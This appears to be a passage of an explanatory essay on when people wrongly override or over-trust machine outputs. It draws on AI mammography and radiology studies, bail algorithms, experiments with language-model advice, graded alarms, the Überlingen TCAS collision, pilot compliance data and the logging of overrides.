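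Waiting longer creates the opposite problem, because a cancer found years later may not have been visible on the first scan. In a 2026 study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans for 46 interval cancers. Even knowing that cancer had followed, they judged 19 of the scans truly negative. The AI had given its highest risk score to 17 of the 46.

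The London readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and Google employees co-wrote the paper. Neither fact changes which women had cancer, but readers might be more cautious about dismissing a flag when the decision affects a patient.

### When professionals start overriding less

Professionals' willingness to override a machine can change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, and 12% by the second year.

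The radiologists may have learned that the AI was right more often than they had assumed. But the number of scans each of them read per month also nearly doubled, so they may have had less time to disagree. Patients' death rates did not change, which is some evidence that the radiologists were not accepting many dangerous errors. That evidence is limited, because many things besides the reading of one scan determine whether a patient dies. A better test would be for other specialists to re-read the rejected scans without knowing what the AI or the radiologist had concluded.

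In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. How often released defendants got into trouble changed little. The election gave the judges a reason to avoid releasing people, but no new information about which recommendations were wrong.

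## What reduces wrongful overrides, and at what cost

Just before elections, the bail judges followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, although they knew no more than usual about which ones were wrong. Many remedies for wrongful overrides also make people agree with a machine more often, which helps if the machine is usually right and does harm if it is usually wrong. A fair test of a remedy should therefore measure both how much it reduces the rejection of correct outputs and how much it increases the acceptance of wrong ones.

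For yes-or-no questions the two combine as follows, where p is the share of outputs that are correct:

share of right decisions = p × (share of correct outputs accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

### Four ways of showing the same advice

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, all 240 participants saw a language model's overall verdict on each asking price. A quarter of them saw nothing else. The others also saw two partial verdicts (one from the photographs, one from the specifications), a written explanation, or both partial verdicts with an explanation for each.

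People with the fullest display accepted more of the correct advice than those who saw only the overall verdict, but rejected less of the wrong advice. The model was right 75% of the time, so the share of right decisions rose from about 62% to 67%:

- Overall verdict only: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- Fullest display: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

The fuller display gained 9.6 points when the advice was correct and lost 8.4 points when it was wrong. The gain and the loss balance when the model is right about 47% of the time (9.6p = 8.4(1 − p), where p is the share of advice that is correct). The same display would add 7.8 points overall with a model that was right 90% of the time, and lose 1.2 points with one that was right 40% of the time.

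This calculation assumes that people would accept and reject advice at the same rates whatever the model's accuracy. That is plausible here because nobody told participants whether their answers were right, but people who saw the results would probably adjust. The calculation also treats accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If the first is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as the second, the fuller display does harm even when the model is right 75% of the time.

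The table separates the two additions, using averages across the four groups, and gives the accuracy above which each one helps.

| What the display added | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Helps if the model is right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% | 55% |
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 33% |
| Both | 67.8% → 77.4% | 43.8% → 35.4% | 47% |

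Explanations seem to have a smaller downside than partial verdicts, but their effect on how often people rejected wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance, so the 33% is a rough figure. Neither addition made people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. People mostly agreed with the machine more often, and a remedy that only increases agreement cannot make them more accurate than the machine, which was right 75% of the time here.

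When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct. Participants may have taken it for confirmation from two sources, but both verdicts came from the same model.

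### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are the most popular remedy. In a meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues, AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further gain on average. In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

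A later experiment in the same work had a much better result. Eighty students answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten. They saw its answer alone or with one kind of additional support.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers adopted | AI errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
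| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(To correct an error, a participant had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.)

The AI's own explanations improved both numbers, so there was no trade-off. The group that saw them was also the only one to beat the AI's 60%. But it had only 20 members, and they still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

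The difference probably arises because a reader can check a logical argument against the question, line by line. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly argues that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. The explanations in the car experiment gave the model's reasons but no new evidence about the car. In the puzzle experiments, participants had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. The experiments also used different AI models, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference.

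By this reasoning, an explanation for a leak alarm should point to something the operator can check, such as the volume missing at the far end of the pipe. Describing how the software reached its conclusion would probably only make the alarm more persuasive, whether or not there was a leak.

### Graded alarms

Most alarms are either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also shows how probable the event is, for example with an amber light for a weak signal and a red one for a strong signal. Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested these alarms in 1988 and found that they could help people divide their attention between tasks.

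The invented leak detector from earlier shows what grading can gain and lose. In a million hours it gave 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose its designers split these into red and amber:

| Alarm | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 500 | 12.3% |
| Amber | 25 | 9,499 | 0.26% |

Operators who answer half of all alarms at random would catch about 48 leaks. If they switched to answering every red alarm and ignoring every amber one, they would catch 70 and answer far fewer alarms. But operators who had been answering every alarm would catch 70 leaks instead of 95 after the same switch. When a missed leak costs 1,000 times as much as a needless shutdown, even an amber alarm justifies action. Grading alarms therefore helps most where staff already ignore many of them, and can do harm where they do not.

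The AI equivalent of a graded alarm is a probability beside each answer. In a puzzle experiment with 100 students, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* found that those who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than those who saw written explanations (37.5% against 16.2%), but adopted fewer of its correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%). With 20 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

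On the logic questions, the probabilities did not improve accuracy. ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the figures did little to help people find them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable measures of uncertainty are harder to obtain from language models than from older prediction software. Designers should check the stated probabilities against actual results before displaying them.

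Software can also use the probabilities to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. The researchers later applied a rule to the puzzle results that took the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the person's. The rule would have got 69.5% of answers right, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. Nobody has yet tried it on new participants, and it would accept the AI's confident errors.

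### Asking people first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. According to Mishra and colleagues, these methods reduce over-reliance but take more effort.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may also increase wrongful overrides, since they then have their own answer to defend. The 27 students in the first puzzle experiment answered first. When the AI was right and they had chosen something else, they ended with a wrong answer about 38% of the time. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less often they switched. Nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from it how much the order mattered.

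Asking for the person's judgment before showing the machine's prediction makes most sense when the person has information that the machine lacks and there is time to compare the two answers. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before the prediction could influence them. It would be impractical for a cockpit warning that requires a response within a few seconds.

### Letting people adjust the output

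People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answer a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in experiments published in 2018. Participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, a limit of two points attracted about as many people as a limit of ten. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because they stayed close to the model.

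If the limit stops a planner from changing a sales forecast of 100 units by more than 5, the change can add at most 5 units of error. Fildes and colleagues found that small adjustments often made sales forecasts worse, which suggests that planners would regularly add error even within the limit. The limit also prevents the large corrections that tended to help. A company could allow those separately and require a written reason.

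This remedy suits forecasts and other numerical estimates. It does little for an operator who must either shut down a pipeline or keep pumping.

### Acting before finding the cause

Some organisations respond to wrongful overrides with an act-first rule, which requires people to act on an output immediately and ask afterwards whether it was correct. If everyone obeys, no correct output is overridden, but people also act on every wrong one. The rule is worthwhile when the probability that the output is correct exceeds the threshold for acting, so it suits actions whose downsides are small compared with the disaster they prevent.

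Pilots train to respond to a "pull up" warning by climbing at once with full power and looking for the reason later. There is usually an exception for daylight flights when the crew can clearly see that there is no danger. If the warning is false, the crew has wasted some fuel and perhaps abandoned a landing. The Superjet's manual also required immediate action on a red warning, but the captain still switched the system off.

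A rule for collision warnings is harder to write because two crews have to act and a controller may be giving them different instructions. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first calls out "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft receive advisories, the two systems coordinate them so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

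### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, one controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while also handling a third at a second workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

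Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller, who had noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as the crew began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot who had no official duties on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his order and said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. Both crews kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

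Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. Its instruction to climb was therefore correct, and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending was a wrongful override. But the crew do not seem to have thought that TCAS was broken. They had two conflicting instructions and had already begun to obey the first. The inquiry assumed that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

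The written rules did not settle whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with a controller. Training objectives issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, and dated August 1997 stated that a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow the TCAS advisory (quoted in ICAO, 2022). The inquiry nevertheless found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew had also been unable to practise with TCAS in a simulator because their airline's simulators did not have it.

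In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said. ICAO approved amended procedures that would take effect in 2003. The British version of the current rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must stop trying to change the aircraft's path, according to *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*.

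Pilots have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller. According to advice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal, TCAS updates faster and more accurately than a controller's radar. In Zurich the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, a third of the time between the advisory and the collision. A pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, according to the same advice. TCAS also coordinates the two crews' instructions, so each is safe only if the other crew does not do the opposite.

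### How often pilots comply

Twenty years after Überlingen, pilots still did not fully comply with TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar data over the busiest part of Europe. Eight seconds after the advisory, only 37.9% of aircraft were climbing or descending at the required rate. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international bodies for controllers and pilots, repeated an early version of this result and added that 34% of crews had moved in the opposite direction.

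Those figures make pilots look worse than they probably were. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a crew that did exactly what the designers expected would take 8.1 seconds and fail a test at 8 seconds. For a later edition, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allowed for reaction time and the limits on acceleration.

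| Measure | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, first method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, second method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weakly, second method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

By the second method, about 86% of crews were responding in the right direction after 8 seconds, though many responded too weakly. The authors suspect that the first method exaggerated the number of opposite responses. By the second method, crews responded in the opposite direction to about 5% of instructions to climb or descend (excluding instructions to level off). Even by this more lenient method, crews fully followed no more than a third of those instructions.

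The radar data cannot show why crews failed to comply. A crew may respond weakly out of caution, surprise or poor flying technique as well as disbelief, so not every failure to comply is a wrongful override. In a separate two-week sample of airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS in a mode that gives no instructions. Most of those crews had probably selected it by mistake.

Training seems to help more than redesigning the display. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for a "crossing climb", in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Measured compliance also depends heavily on the measure used. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory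 lasted, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the advisory through the autopilot or its guidance display. It also offers one that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, which gives crews fewer occasions to doubt them.

### When obedience is the mistake

These rules risk making people obey a machine when it is wrong. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so a faulty report can produce a dangerous instruction. A correct instruction can also become wrong as the situation changes. The Boeing's pilots at Überlingen responded correctly and died, because TCAS continued to issue instructions to descend while the Tupolev was descending too. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have reversed the instructions in time to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal.

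The rules deal with this partly through exceptions. Under ICAO's procedures, stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. These exceptions are safer than a general permission to use judgement, because each depends on another warning that the crew can recognise at once. An exception that depends on the operators' own diagnosis makes wrongful overrides possible again. Enbridge's ten-minute shutdown rule failed at Marshall after staff decided that the cause was column separation and used a different procedure that gave them more time.

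A rule of acting on a warning before checking it suits terrain alarms, because a climb is nearly always safe and pilots have no time to investigate. It also suits pipelines, although operators have minutes rather than seconds and can investigate after stopping the pumps. It suited the American bomber crews who started their engines in 1980, but it would have been indefensible as a rule for launching missiles.

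When obeying a wrong output would do serious, irreversible harm, as in jailing a defendant or operating on a patient, people need time and an independent check. Giving them explanations they can verify and asking for their judgement before they see the output suit these cases better, even though people will still reject some correct outputs.

### Logging overrides

Working out these trade-offs for a real control room requires a record of what happened. A useful log contains each output, the person's response, their reason and, later, whether the output was correct. It has to include accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because rejected outputs alone can show wrongful overrides but not over-reliance. Automatic recording is better than self-reporting. Michalski and Drozdowski could study so many advisories because transponders transmit a message when TCAS issues an advisory.

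The evidence that logging itself changes behaviour is indirect. The two authors urge airlines to monitor their crews' responses and give them feedback, but did not test the effect. Feedback should at least give people a chance to learn which of their reasons are good. The Scottish screening study recorded why readers dismissed the AI's flags, so researchers could later count how many cancers followed each reason. If "no change since the last scan" turned out to be a much worse reason than "looks benign", readers could distrust the first and keep using the second.

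Scoring operators' decisions takes a long time when real events are rare. With the invented leak detector, about one alarm in 106 is real, so an operator who ignored 100 alarms in a row would have a 39% chance of being right every time. Companies can pool logs from many sites or insert test alarms with known answers, as airport security does by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

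If managers use the results to punish employees for wrongful overrides but never for accepting wrong outputs, the safest course for an employee is to accept every output.
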